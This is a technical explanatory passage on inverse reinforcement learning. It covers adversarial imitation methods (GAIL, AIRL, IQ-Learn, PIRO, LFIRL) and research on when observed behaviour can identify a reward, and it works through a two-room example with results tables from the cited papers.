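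With a regulariser, some mismatch x remains between the observed and predicted occupancies. For ψ(r) = 0.05‖r‖², the mismatch penalty is ψ∗(x) = 5‖x‖², and the best reward is r = 10x. The same regulariser kept the reward estimate for the faultless expert B finite, at about (−0.9, 0.2, 1.2, −0.5), which is ten times the remaining mismatch, (−0.09, 0.02, 0.12, −0.05).

Exact matching is a poor goal when data are limited. In a large environment, most state-action pairs never appear in the recordings, and a learner that matched the recorded frequencies exactly would have to avoid all the missing pairs. Abbeel and Ng's feature matching is a looser alternative, but it may fail to imitate the expert if the chosen features cannot explain the behaviour. Ho and Ermon wanted a regulariser that works with small samples without restricting the reward to a few features.

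### Generative adversarial imitation learning

The regulariser they chose requires every reward to be positive and charges

Σ d_E(s,a) [ r(s,a) − log(1 − e^(−r(s,a))) ].

Subtracting this from r·(d_E − d_π) leaves Σ [ d_E log(1 − e^(−r)) − d_π r ]. With D = 1 − e^(−r), a number between 0 and 1, this becomes

Σ [ d_E(s,a) log D(s,a) + d_π(s,a) log(1 − D(s,a)) ].

This is the usual objective for training a classifier to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, where D is the estimated probability that a pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon's own D is the probability that it came from the learner.) Setting the derivative for one pair to zero gives d_E/D = d_π/(1−D), so the best classifier is

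D(s,a) = d_E(s,a) / (d_E(s,a) + d_π(s,a)).

Suppose the expert in the two rooms is the soft-optimal person with reward (0, 0, 1, 0), and the learner starts by choosing every action with equal probability.

| State and action | Expert | Learner | D | Reward, −log(1−D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, stay) | 0.278 | 0.375 | 0.426 | 0.555 |
| (1, switch) | 0.394 | 0.375 | 0.513 | 0.719 |
| (2, stay) | 0.260 | 0.125 | 0.675 | 1.124 |
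| (2, switch) | 0.067 | 0.125 | 0.350 | 0.431 |

Staying in the warm room earns the highest reward because the expert does it about twice as often as the learner.

Putting the best D back into the objective gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, minus 2 log 2. If m is the average of d_E and d_π, this divergence is

Σ d_E log(d_E/m) + Σ d_π log(d_π/m).

It is zero when the occupancy measures are equal and 2 log 2, or 1.39, when they have no state-action pair in common. In the example it is 0.04. The learner tries to minimise it, with an optional entropy bonus.

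The method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), takes its name from generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images by training a generator against a classifier. Both the policy and the classifier, or discriminator, are neural networks. GAIL repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its state-action pairs.
2. Improve the discriminator slightly at separating these pairs from the expert's.
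3. Improve the policy slightly, using −log(1−D) as the reward.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones, it almost always reached at least 70 percent of the expert's performance. On the hardest, making a humanoid figure walk, it equalled the expert with every amount of demonstration data they tried. Behavioural cloning, which learns to predict the expert's action in each recorded state, never exceeded 60 percent on that task, but it learned a simple reaching task from fewer demonstrations than GAIL. Training GAIL took about as much practice in the simulator as training the expert from the true reward.

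### Whether imitation needs a reward

When the learner's occupancies match the expert's, D is 1/2 and the reward is log 2 for every state-action pair. A new agent trained on this reward would act at random, even in the original rooms, because every action earns the same reward. For this reason, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* does not fully count GAIL as an IRL method.

Ho and Ermon don't consider this a great loss. They point out that researchers often judge IRL algorithms by the behaviour that the learned costs produce, and that a cost function explains the expert's behaviour but doesn't specify how the learner should act. If the goal is imitation, computing a cost first adds a lot of unnecessary computation.

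Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, go further and argue that imitation is strictly easier than IRL. Any Q-function that solves their version of IRL also predicts the expert's choices as well as possible, but many functions that predict those choices equally well imply the wrong reward. They therefore recommend behavioural cloning for imitation. Critics have traditionally objected that its errors compound, because one wrong action can lead to a state that the demonstrations do not cover, where the next action is a guess. This mattered little in their tests. On a simulated lunar landing task with 15 demonstrations, behavioural cloning scored 107.4 percent of the expert's average, compared with 106.1 percent for their own IRL method. With one demonstration, behavioural cloning scored 103.4 percent and the IRL method 107.3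 percent, but scores varied by more than ten points between episodes.

Denmark's car tax illustrated the case for keeping the reward. An analyst can add a new tax or a coupon to an inferred reward and compute the new behaviour, but a copied policy contains no reward to add them to. Rawat and Rust add that predicting behaviour alone does not show whether people would be better off after such a change.

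### Adversarial IRL

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept GAIL's contest between policy and discriminator but changed the form of the discriminator so that a reward would survive training. Their method, AIRL, starts from

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / [ exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s) ],

where π is the learner's current policy, which the method knows, and f is the function to learn. The policy's reward is log D − log(1−D), which simplifies to f(s,a) − log π(a|s). The learner therefore maximises f plus an entropy bonus, as in maximum entropy IRL. When the policies match, D is still 1/2 everywhere, but now this means that exp(f) equals the expert's policy, so f = log π_E.

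In the two rooms, f ends at (−0.882, −0.534, −0.231, −1.579), the reward that Magnac and Thesmar's formula gives for V = 0. An agent with this reward keeps the person's old habits in new environments. If the door jams, the agent pushes it 59 percent of the time, as often as the person used to walk through, instead of 50 percent.

Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward g and a shaping term:

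f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function h plays the part of a potential, and g may depend only on the current state. They proved that training then recovers the true reward up to a constant, with h equal to V up to a constant, under three conditions:

- transitions are deterministic,
- the true reward depends only on the state,
- a chain of links connects all states, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step.

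The links rule out remaining shaping. If two state-only rewards explain the same behaviour, their difference must have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). This difference cannot depend on the action, so Φ must be equal at all the states that the agent can reach from s in one step. The links extend this equality to every state, so Φ is constant, and so is the difference between the rewards.

The two rooms meet the first and third conditions but not the second, because the person enjoys staying in the warm room but not walking out of it. The log-odds of choosing the warm room are 0.35 from the cold room and 1.35 from the warm one. They would be equal if the reward depended only on the current room, so no state-only g fits. If the person instead enjoyed every period that begins in the warm room, including those spent leaving it, r would be (0, 0, 1, 1). The probability of choosing the warm room would then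 be 0.62 from either room, and AIRL's equations would correctly give g(2) − g(1) = 1.

The best-known experiment used a simulated four-legged "ant". Fu and colleagues learned a reward from demonstrations of the ant running forwards. They then shrank and disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward. Under the new policy, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its two hind legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations.

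| What they transferred to the disabled ant | Score |
|---|---|
| GAIL's policy | −58.8 |
| Reward from an earlier adversarial method, state-only | −43.4 |
| AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| True reward | 315.5 |

AIRL was the only learned option that moved the ant forwards, but it achieved less than half the score of the true reward.

Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance. On a running task where the agent's body did not change, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one, while GAIL scored 1,643. A designer therefore has to decide in advance whether the expert's reward depends on actions.

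### Learning Q and reading off the reward

GAIL and AIRL each train two networks against each other. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, needed only one function, because a soft-optimal agent's Q-function gives its policy through the softmax rule and its reward through the smoothed Bellman equation:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), with V(s) = log Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)).

IQ-Learn substitutes this formula into the regularised IRL problem. For a penalty on squared rewards, it chooses Q to maximise

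Σ d_E(s,a) [ r(s,a) − r(s,a)²/(4α) ] − (1−γ) V(s₀),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Without the squared term this is the scaled likelihood from maximum entropy IRL, with Q as the unknown instead of r. The objective is still concave, now in Q. When there are only a few possible actions, the method needs no separate policy network. In continuous tasks it does train one, but both networks work towards compatible goals.

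With a single demonstration of the humanoid task, IQ-Learn scored 5,227 and GAIL scored 233, compared with the expert's 5,313. On a hopping task, the rewards recovered from Q had a correlation of 0.99 with the true rewards. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that these rewards are hard to transfer because they depend on the environment's transitions.

Kang and colleagues raise the more basic objection that recovering the reward from Q is not valid, because a Q-function that matches the expert's occupancies need not satisfy the Bellman equation for the expert's true reward at every state-action pair.

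In the two rooms, the true Q is (0.882, 1.231, 2.231, 0.882), and the formula gives the true reward, (0, 0, 1, 0). Adding 5 to both entries for the warm room leaves the choices unchanged, but the formula then gives (0, −2.5, 3.5, 5), so leaving the warm room has the highest reward. To be consistent with the true reward, Q(1, switch) would have to rise to 3.731, half the warm room's new value, but it is still 1.231.

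IQ-Learn's formula for recovering a reward from Q is algebraically valid, since any Q satisfies the Bellman equation for the reward computed from it. That reward can still differ from the expert's by a shaping term. IQ-Learn's regulariser determines which of the candidate rewards it recovers, and also shifts the learned policy slightly away from the expert's.

Kang and colleagues' own method, GLADIUS, adds the missing information through an anchor action in every state. It minimises the sum of the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices and the squared violation of the Bellman equation at the anchor action. The data contain only one next state for each choice, so a direct estimate of the squared violation would include random variation in the next state. A second network learns the average value of the next state, which lets the method subtract this variation without estimating the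 transition function.

The table shows each method's average percentage error in estimating the rewards from simulated data for Rust's bus problem. Replacing an engine costs 5, and keeping it costs 1 per unit of mileage.

| Method | 50 buses | 5,000 buses |
|---|---|---|
| Rust's algorithm, given the true transitions | 3.62 | 0.40 |
| GLADIUS | 3.44 | 0.12 |
| Behavioural cloning | 80.55 | 46.45 |
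| IQ-Learn | 114.13 | 119.18 |

A hundred times more data did not help IQ-Learn, which suggests that the problem is not sampling error. But the comparison favours GLADIUS, because its objective includes the true reward of one action in every state, while IQ-Learn's published objective does not. The error measure also gives most weight to common situations, so errors in rare ones count for little. With 50 buses, GLADIUS estimated the cost of keeping an engine at mileage 10 as 13.7 instead of 10, because nobody in the data had kept one that long.

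The correlation of 0.99 on the hopping task is consistent with these errors because correlation, unlike percentage error, does not depend on the scale or overall level of the rewards.

### Steadier updates and shorter training

Adversarial training can be unstable, as the two-room example shows. Suppose GAIL's learner fully optimises the rewards in the first table instead of taking a small step. The best policy is B, which never stays in the cold room and never leaves the warm one. Only the expert now takes those two actions, so the new optimal discriminator gives them a probability of 1 of coming from the expert, which makes their reward unlimited. The next policy therefore switches to them.

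One remedy is to take a single step of policy improvement for each step of reward learning, and to try to increase the likelihood of the expert's actions. However, in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) point out that a fixed schedule of step sizes cannot guarantee that each step raises the likelihood. The gradient d_E − d_r is accurate only near the current reward. For example, starting from a reward of zero in the two rooms, a step size of 100 lowers the scaled log-likelihood from −0.69 to −6.5, while an approximation that keeps the old policy fixed predicts a rise to 2.4.

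The framework subtracts from this approximation a penalty for how far the reward moves, large enough to make the result a lower bound on the true likelihood. The bound equals the likelihood at the current reward, so any change that raises the bound must also raise the likelihood. The likelihood therefore improves steadily as long as the policy for each reward is exact. The practical algorithm, PIRO, uses adaptive step sizes to approximate this guarantee. In simulated robot tasks and a study of real animal behaviour, PIRO matched or exceeded earlier methods at imitation and reward recovery, and its training was more stable.

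PIRO still alternates between reward and policy. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, removed the alternation for tasks with continuous actions, such as steering angles. Their method, LFIRL, first trains a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into an expert-like action through many small corrections. These corrections estimate the gradient of log π(a|s) with respect to the action. For a soft-optimal expert, log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) at a temperature of 1, and V does not depend on the action, so this is also the gradient of Q. If drivers on a certain bend steer at about 5 degrees, for example, the corrections push 8 degrees back towards 5, and Q must rise in that direction. LFIRL then works through three stages, each only once:

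1. Fit a Q-function to these gradients, and compute V from it.
2. Estimate an offset for each state, because gradients contain no information about the level of Q.
3. Compute the reward as Q(s,a) − γV(s′), and train a network to predict it.

The offset is the missing number for each state that an economist supplies with an anchor. LFIRL instead favours offsets that keep the implied rewards small, and assigns zero value to states where the task has ended.

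The table gives the average correlation between learned and true rewards across six tasks, and the training time on one of them, a simulated robot working in a kitchen. ML-IRL is the kind of single-step method that PIRO improves on, and DRAIL is a version of GAIL that uses a diffusion model as its discriminator.

| Method | Average correlation | Hours on the kitchen task |
|---|---|---|
| LFIRL, including its diffusion policy | 0.77 | 1.87 |
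| ML-IRL | 0.69 | 18.42 |
| AIRL | 0.66 | 9.55 |
| DRAIL | 0.63 | 3.33 |
| IQ-Learn | 0.53 | 13.72 |

Across the six tasks, LFIRL took 41 to 69 percent less time than the fastest competitor. Its results worsened when the researchers removed half or three quarters of the demonstrations, because the first stage learns only from the recorded actions and ones close to them. The comparisons used the original environments, so they do not show whether the offsets chosen by preferring small rewards would still be right after a change like the jammed door.

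## What behaviour can determine about reward, 2016 to 2026

An observer could watch the person in the two rooms for years and still not know what that person would do if the door jammed, because several rewards explain the same behaviour equally well. From 2016, researchers worked out exactly what behaviour leaves undetermined about the reward and which further observations would determine it.

Amin and Singh (2016) noted in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the same behaviour may be optimal under two rewards that would lead to different behaviour in other environments. This ambiguity is separate from the familiar problems of constant and rescaled rewards, and watching the agent in other environments can remove it.

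### One person in many tasks

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) developed the idea by splitting the reward into an intrinsic reward that stays the same in every task and a known reward for each task. For example, a driver who is parallel parking wants to get into the space without boxing in the neighbouring cars. A designer can easily write a reward for getting into the space, and would like to learn the driver's other concerns from behaviour. Amin and colleagues assume that the person acts optimally for the sum of the two rewards and that both depend only on the state.

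Two intrinsic rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by a constant. To prove this, choose a task reward that exactly cancels the second intrinsic reward, so that a person with that intrinsic reward is indifferent between all policies. If the two intrinsic rewards differ by more than a constant, a person with the first still prefers some states to others, and will act on that preference in a task that lets them choose between those states.

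An observer who can choose the tasks can find the intrinsic reward by binary search. Suppose nobody can leave the cold room, so a person in the warm room either stays or leaves for good. The cold room has reward 0. The warm room has reward 0.6, but the observer knows only that it is between −1 and 1. In each task, the observer subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every period in the warm room. The person stays when that amount is 0 or 0.5 but leaves when it is 0.75 or 0.625, so the reward must be between 0.5 and 0.625.

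Each demonstration halves the interval. In a larger environment, the observer can set a different charge for every state at once, so the number of demonstrations doesn't depend on the number of states. Seven demonstrations are enough to estimate every reward to within 0.01. The method also recovers the scale of the reward, because the charges provide a unit of measurement.

Because the observer usually can't choose the tasks, Amin and colleagues also considered a machine that proposes a policy for each new task and gets a demonstration only if its policy falls short of the best one by more than ε. The machine keeps an ellipsoid of candidate rewards and chooses its policy using the one at the centre. Each such mistake rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the machine replaces it with the smallest ellipsoid that contains the other half. With d unknown rewards, it makes at most 2d(d+1) log(4√d/ε)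 mistakes, whatever the tasks are. For ten unknown rewards and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 1,065.

That is a worst case, but if the tasks are unfavourable enough, every method makes at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes. The machine may also never learn the full reward. For example, if every task is the same, it can avoid further mistakes by copying the first demonstration, and the later tasks add no information.

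### Every reward that fits a soft-optimal agent

For soft-optimal agents, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, described the ambiguity in a single environment with a formula much like Magnac and Thesmar's. At temperature 1, the rewards that make a policy π soft-optimal are exactly those of the form

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) + v(s),

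where v is any function of the state and becomes the value function for that reward.

The reward log π (the case v = 0) always fits, so any policy that gives every action positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward, even if its probabilities were picked at random. Behaviour in one environment therefore cannot refute the assumption that an agent with a fixed policy is soft-optimal, unless the observer also restricts the reward.

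### Deadlines and restricted rewards

A deadline can remove the ambiguity even in a single environment. Potential shaping normally changes every policy's return by the same amount, but with a deadline after T steps, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) remains and gives the agent a reason to end in some states rather than others.

Suppose the person in the cold room must leave the building after two choices. Nothing follows the second choice, so its log-odds are r₁ − r₂ in the cold room and r₃ − r₄ in the warm one. The log-odds of the first choice also depend on how much better it is to spend the last period in one room than the other, which connects the rewards in the two rooms. These three observed log-odds determine the four rewards up to a constant.

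Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a general condition for when behaviour identifies the reward of a soft-optimal agent with a finite horizon, deterministic moves and a reward that doesn't change over time. They draw a graph with a point for each state-action pair and an arrow to each pair that can come next. If there is a path from every point to every other, behaviour over a long enough horizon identifies the reward up to a constant exactly when the graph is aperiodic, meaning that no number greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle. One action that leaves the agent where it is makes such a graph aperiodic, because it creates a cycle of length 1.

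The condition fails for a commuter who alternates between home and the office, with a choice of activities at each, because every cycle has even length. Adding 5 to the reward for everything the commuter does at home raises every possible return by the same amount, since the commuter is at home on the same steps whatever they choose. No observation can therefore show which place they prefer. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to infer a mouse's preferences should design the maze so that the mouse can stay still.

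Random outcomes can also hide preferences. If chance alone decides which room a person is in next, preferring the warm room has no effect on their behaviour. Cao and colleagues extended the result to random moves, provided that in each state the agent has as many actions with linearly independent effects as there are possible next states.

If the reward can change over time, the ambiguity returns at every step. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) deal with this by looking for the reward with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline and keeps one reward for as long as it can explain the choices. They proved that no other explanation has fewer changes, but it is an assumption that the agent's preferences change so rarely.

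Without a deadline, an observer can restrict the reward instead, by using the economists' anchor actions or by letting the reward depend only on the state, as AIRL does. Cao and colleagues found that Fu and colleagues, in their conditions for AIRL, had not stated precisely what actions the agent needs. An agent with only one action reveals nothing about its reward, even if its environment links all the states. Cao and colleagues also gave a test of the state-only assumption. A state-only reward can explain a policy only if a system of |S|·|A| equations in |S| unknowns has a solution, and for most policies it has none.

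### What each link loses

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats each object in the chain from reward to behaviour as a function of the reward. In a given environment, the reward determines the Q-function, the Q-function determines a policy, and the policy determines the probability of each trajectory. Information about the reward that is lost at one step can't be recovered from a later one. For example, two rewards with the same Q-function also have the same policy and trajectory probabilities.

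They let the reward R(s,a,s′) also depend on the next state, as when a bet pays out only if it wins. The table lists what an observer with unlimited data could still not determine.

| What the observer knows | Changes to the reward that remain possible |
|---|---|
| Q-function | Moving reward between possible next states without changing the average for any state and action, and any change on impossible transitions |
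| Soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational policy | The same changes, and potential shaping |
| Trajectories from either of these policies | The same changes as for the policy, and any change on transitions the agent can never reach |
| Optimal policy | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal in every state |
| Trajectories from an optimal policy | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal in the states the agent visits |

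The Q-function depends on rewards only through their averages, so a coin flip for 2 or nothing gives the same Q-function as a certain reward of 1. If the reward depends only on the state and action, the Q-function determines it exactly.

A soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational policy depends on the differences between Q-values in each state but not on their overall level, which is what shaping changes. The two models usually predict different behaviour for the same reward, but they leave the same ambiguity about what the reward is.

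For the last two rows, Skalse and colleagues assume that the agent takes each optimal action at least some of the time, so any action it never takes must be suboptimal. Without this assumption, the zero reward would again be consistent with any behaviour.

Trajectories from an optimal agent determine the least about the reward, but they still constrain it slightly in unvisited states. Suppose the person stays in the cold room for ever under the reward (1, 0, x, y). The observer never sees the warm room, but x must be less than 2 and y less than 3, or the person would have had a reason to go there.

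### Why mistakes are informative

A soft-optimal agent's behaviour reveals more about the reward than perfect behaviour does, because the frequency of each mistake shows how much it costs.

Suppose a small heater raises the reward for staying in the cold room from 0 to 0.1. An optimal person still goes straight to the warm room, so an observer can't detect the heater's effect. A soft-optimal person with a temperature parameter of 1 leaves the cold room with probability 0.556, down from 0.586 without the heater. An observer would need roughly a thousand recorded choices in the cold room for this difference to exceed two standard errors.

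Only mistakes that depend on the reward are informative in this way. If the person pressed the wrong button a tenth of the time regardless of the reward, the observer could work out the intended actions but not how much the person preferred them.

People's judgements can reveal things that their behaviour does not. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons between short pieces of behaviour, including a piece with no steps, determine the reward of every possible transition, and so also the constant that no policy can reveal. For example, at temperature 1, if somebody prefers one period of sitting in the warm room to nothing at all 73 percent of the time, the reward for that period is 1.

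### When the ambiguity is harmless

The remaining ambiguity does not matter if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same answer to the question at hand. Shaping, for example, does not matter to someone who wants an optimal policy in the original environment. Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of data are enough to identify such a policy, including unlimited trajectories from any of the three behavioural models.

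Error-free comparisons between pieces of behaviour can be insufficient to determine a reward, because they show the order of preferences but not how strong they are. If somebody prefers a warm room to a corridor and the corridor to a cold room, we don't know whether they would leave the corridor for an even chance of the warm room or the cold one.

Whether behaviour reveals enough about reward also depends on what the reward will be used for. An unlimited record of soft-optimal behaviour is enough to rank all policies in the original environment, but it may not be enough to predict what the person will do in a different environment.

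### The same rooms with a jammed door

With the heater, the true reward is r = (0.1, 0, 1, 0). Potential shaping with Φ(1) = 0 and Φ(2) = 1 turns it into r′ = (0.1, 0.5, 0.5, −1). The two rewards lead to the same behaviour in the original rooms, but not when the door jams.

| Environment and reward | Q∗ for "stay" in state 1 | Q∗ for "switch" in state 1 | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, r | 0.6 | 1 | switch |
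| Original, r′ | 0.6 | 1 | switch |
| Door jammed, r | 0.2 | 0.1 | stay |
| Door jammed, r′ | 0.6 | 1 | switch |

The shaped reward r′ gives 0.5 for "switch" in anticipation of the person reaching the warm room. When the door jams, the person no longer gets there, but r′ still gives the 0.5. A soft-optimal person with the true reward would push the jammed door 47.5 percent of the time, while r′ predicts 60 percent.

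Observing the person in both environments removes the ambiguity. Let some of the recordings start in each room, so that the observer learns the choices in both rooms even when the door is jammed. In the original environment, the choice probabilities are (0.444, 0.556, 0.790, 0.210). Taking logarithms and applying Cao and colleagues' formula gives

- r₁ = −0.812 + ½v(1),
- r₂ = −0.587 + v(1) − ½v(2),
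- r₃ = −0.236 + ½v(2),
- r₄ = −1.560 + v(2) − ½v(1).

When the door is jammed, both actions in the cold room lead to the same place, so only their immediate rewards matter. The person stays with probability 0.525, so r₁ − r₂ = log(0.525/0.475) = 0.1. Putting the first two lines into this equation gives v(2) − v(1) = 0.649, and the four rewards become

(−0.812, −0.912, 0.088, −0.912) + ½v(1).

This is the true reward, (0.1, 0, 1, 0), plus the same constant in every entry. Observing behaviour cannot determine the constant, and it makes no difference in any environment where the person keeps choosing for ever.

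The calculation didn't use the person's choices in the warm room while the door was jammed, so they can serve as a check. The recovered reward predicts that, with the door jammed, the probability of leaving the warm room is 0.188, down from 0.210, because the person could not get back in.

### Two environments in general

Cao and colleagues proved a general version. Changing the first environment's value function by w changes the recovered reward by w(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) w(s′). Changing the second environment's value function by w̃ changes the recovered reward by w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ P̃(s′|s,a) w̃(s′), where P̃ and γ̃ are that environment's transition probabilities and discount factor. If these two expressions can be equal for every state and action only when w or w̃ is constant, then observing the agent in both environments determines the reward up to a constant.

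To be useful in practice, the second environment has to differ enough from the first. If the door jams only one time in a hundred, the theorem still applies to the two rooms, but errors in the estimated choice probabilities affect the recovered reward roughly a hundred times more strongly. Cao and colleagues point out that the equations should be well conditioned, meaning small errors in the data should not cause large errors in the solution.

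Instead of changing the door, the observer could compare two people with the same tastes but different patience, provided that their discount factors are known. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studied the case where they are unknown. In a toy environment with two experts, every pair of assumed discount factors gave a reward that reproduced both experts' behaviour and was unique up to a constant. About 40 percent of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks, so a unique answer can still be wrong. With the full sets of experts, only the correct discount factors fitted.

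### Rewards that depend on what happens next

The two-room calculation also assumed that pushing a jammed door has the same reward as walking through an open one. If the reward depends on the next state, the two rewards can differ. Someone might enjoy walking through the door but hate pushing it in vain, and we could never learn this by watching them in the original rooms.

Skalse and colleagues proved that rewards that are indistinguishable in one environment can differ by any amount in another. However numbers are assigned to the state-action pairs whose transition probabilities differ between the old and new environments, some reward is indistinguishable from the true one in the old environment but has exactly those numbers as its average rewards for those pairs in the new one.

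Suppose the door sticks one time in five in the original environment and two times in five in the new one. The true reward for trying it is 0 whether it opens or sticks. A false reward pays −10 when the door opens and 40 when it sticks. In the original environment its average is 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 40 = 0, matching the true reward. In the new one its average is 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 40 = 10, so anyone using it would wrongly predict that the person will love trying the door. Other pairs of payoffs that average 0 in the original environment can give any average in the new one.

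Even someone who knew the entire Q-function in the original environment could not rule out the false reward. However, the theorem allows rewards of any size. If the chance of sticking rose only from 20 to 21 percent, the false reward would need values of −200 and 800 to have the same effect. An observer who knows a limit on the size of the rewards therefore has some protection against false rewards when the change is small.

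Assuming that the reward depends only on the state and action rules out this problem, although shaping remains possible, as r′ shows. The assumption is reasonable if the person's feelings about an action do not depend on its outcome, or if the outcome is part of the next state and is rewarded there.

### Choosing where to watch

Two environments can be enough, but an observer still has to work out which ones to use. Demonstrations are often hard to collect, while the environment may be easy to change. A robotics lab, for example, can easily alter an object's weight but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. Villin and colleagues developed a method that chooses the environment for each new demonstration from a fixed list. The environments share a reward but differ in their transition probabilities or starting states.

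One measure of how informative an environment is about the reward is the curvature of the soft-optimal value as a function of the reward. If the curvature is high in some direction, a small change to the reward in that direction changes the agent's behaviour a lot, so a few demonstrations are enough to detect it. If the curvature is zero, the change does not affect behaviour, and no number of demonstrations can reveal it.

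In the original two rooms, the curvature is zero along (0, 1/2, −1/2, −1), the shaping term by which r′ differs from r. When the door jams, adding this term to the reward raises the log-odds of pushing the door by 1/2. An observer who has already watched the person in the original rooms should therefore record the next demonstration with the door jammed.

The method has two phases:

1. **Warm-up.** Collect demonstrations from each environment in turn until the reward estimate is accurate enough to compute the curvatures reliably.
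2. **Active phase.** Choose the environment that would add the most information in directions where the earlier demonstrations have provided little, then update the estimate and repeat.

After n rounds with m trajectories each, the loss in the worst environment on the list is at most on the order of d⋆d_U/(nm), ignoring logarithmic factors. The loss is how far a policy optimised for the estimated reward falls short of the best policy under the true reward. Here d_U is the number of independent directions of the reward that the listed environments can reveal, and d⋆ also accounts for how noisy the demonstrations are. The guarantee requires that the warm-up take at most half of the rounds and that m not be too large.

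Doubling the number of trajectories therefore halves the bound. The number of environments on the list affects only the length of the warm-up. This matters when many environments are redundant, because an observer who keeps visiting all of them in turn wastes most of the demonstrations. For an environment that is not on the list, the bound has a second term for directions of the reward that none of the listed environments reveal. A better list can reduce this term, but more demonstrations cannot.

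Villin and colleagues tested the method on sets of ten randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. When all ten revealed the same information, choosing between them made no difference. The table gives the results for a set in which some environments were much more informative than others. It shows the worst loss over 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations, multiplied by 100.

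| How the learner collected and used demonstrations | Worst loss × 100 |
|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 12.6 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 13.6 |
| An earlier method for choosing environments | 16.5 |
| Each environment in turn | 19.6 |
| IRL in a single environment | 24.4 |
| Behavioural cloning in a single environment | 20.0 |

When both learned from a single environment, IRL did worse than copying the expert's policy. The learned reward transferred better than a policy here only when the learner had seen several environments, though better transfer is the usual argument for learning a reward.

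Another test used 100 random mazes with three possible goals. Actively choosing mazes from the start took 20 trajectories to reach the accuracy that visiting the mazes in turn reached with 100. The version with a warm-up took about 60 trajectories to catch up with the version without one. The theorem does not cover the version without a warm-up, which saved the most trajectories. Villin and colleagues suspect that their warm-up is longer than necessary.

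The method often chose mazes with no route to any goal. In an open maze of this kind, the expert moves at random, which shows that all reachable squares have the same reward. This rules out many rewards that would fit the expert's behaviour in a solvable maze.

All these environments were small enough to solve exactly, and the simulated experts were soft-optimal with a temperature given to the learner. The amount of computation also grows with the number of environments, because the learner has to find an optimal policy for each one whenever it updates the reward.

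## When the assumed link between reward and behaviour is wrong, 2018 to 2026

Results on identifying a reward assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into behaviour, but nobody knows this exactly for people. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. An observer who instead assumes that the student overvalues immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A machine that acted on this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

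### One behaviour, several explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat both the reward and the behavioural model, which they call a planner, as unknown. They look for pairs of planner and reward that produce the observed policy. Four such pairs fit the person who walks to the warm room and stays there.

| Planner | Reward |
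|---|---|
| Maximises the return | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Minimises the return | (0, 0, −1, 0) |
| Follows a fixed habit, whatever the reward | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

A helper who believed the second row would try to keep the person out of the warm room. Observing the person in more environments removes much of the ambiguity when the behavioural model is correct, but it does not help here, because someone who minimises −r acts like someone who maximises r in every environment. Changing the door could rule out a simple habit as the explanation, but not a habit that includes a response for every possible door.

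Every reward is compatible with every policy, because there is always a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward is. So for anything a helper does, there is a compatible reward under which its loss is at least half of the largest possible loss.

The usual remedy for having too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and argue as follows.

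1. Applying a planner to a reward gives the policy and takes only a few extra instructions. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few more instructions turn the policy into a fixed habit with zero reward. The habit is therefore almost as simple as the simplest compatible pair.
3. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also takes only a few instructions, so the minimiser of −r is about as simple as the maximiser of r.

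This depends on the programming language. A language designed for the purpose could represent the right pair with a single symbol. The argument assumes that these basic operations are short to write, as they are in ordinary languages.

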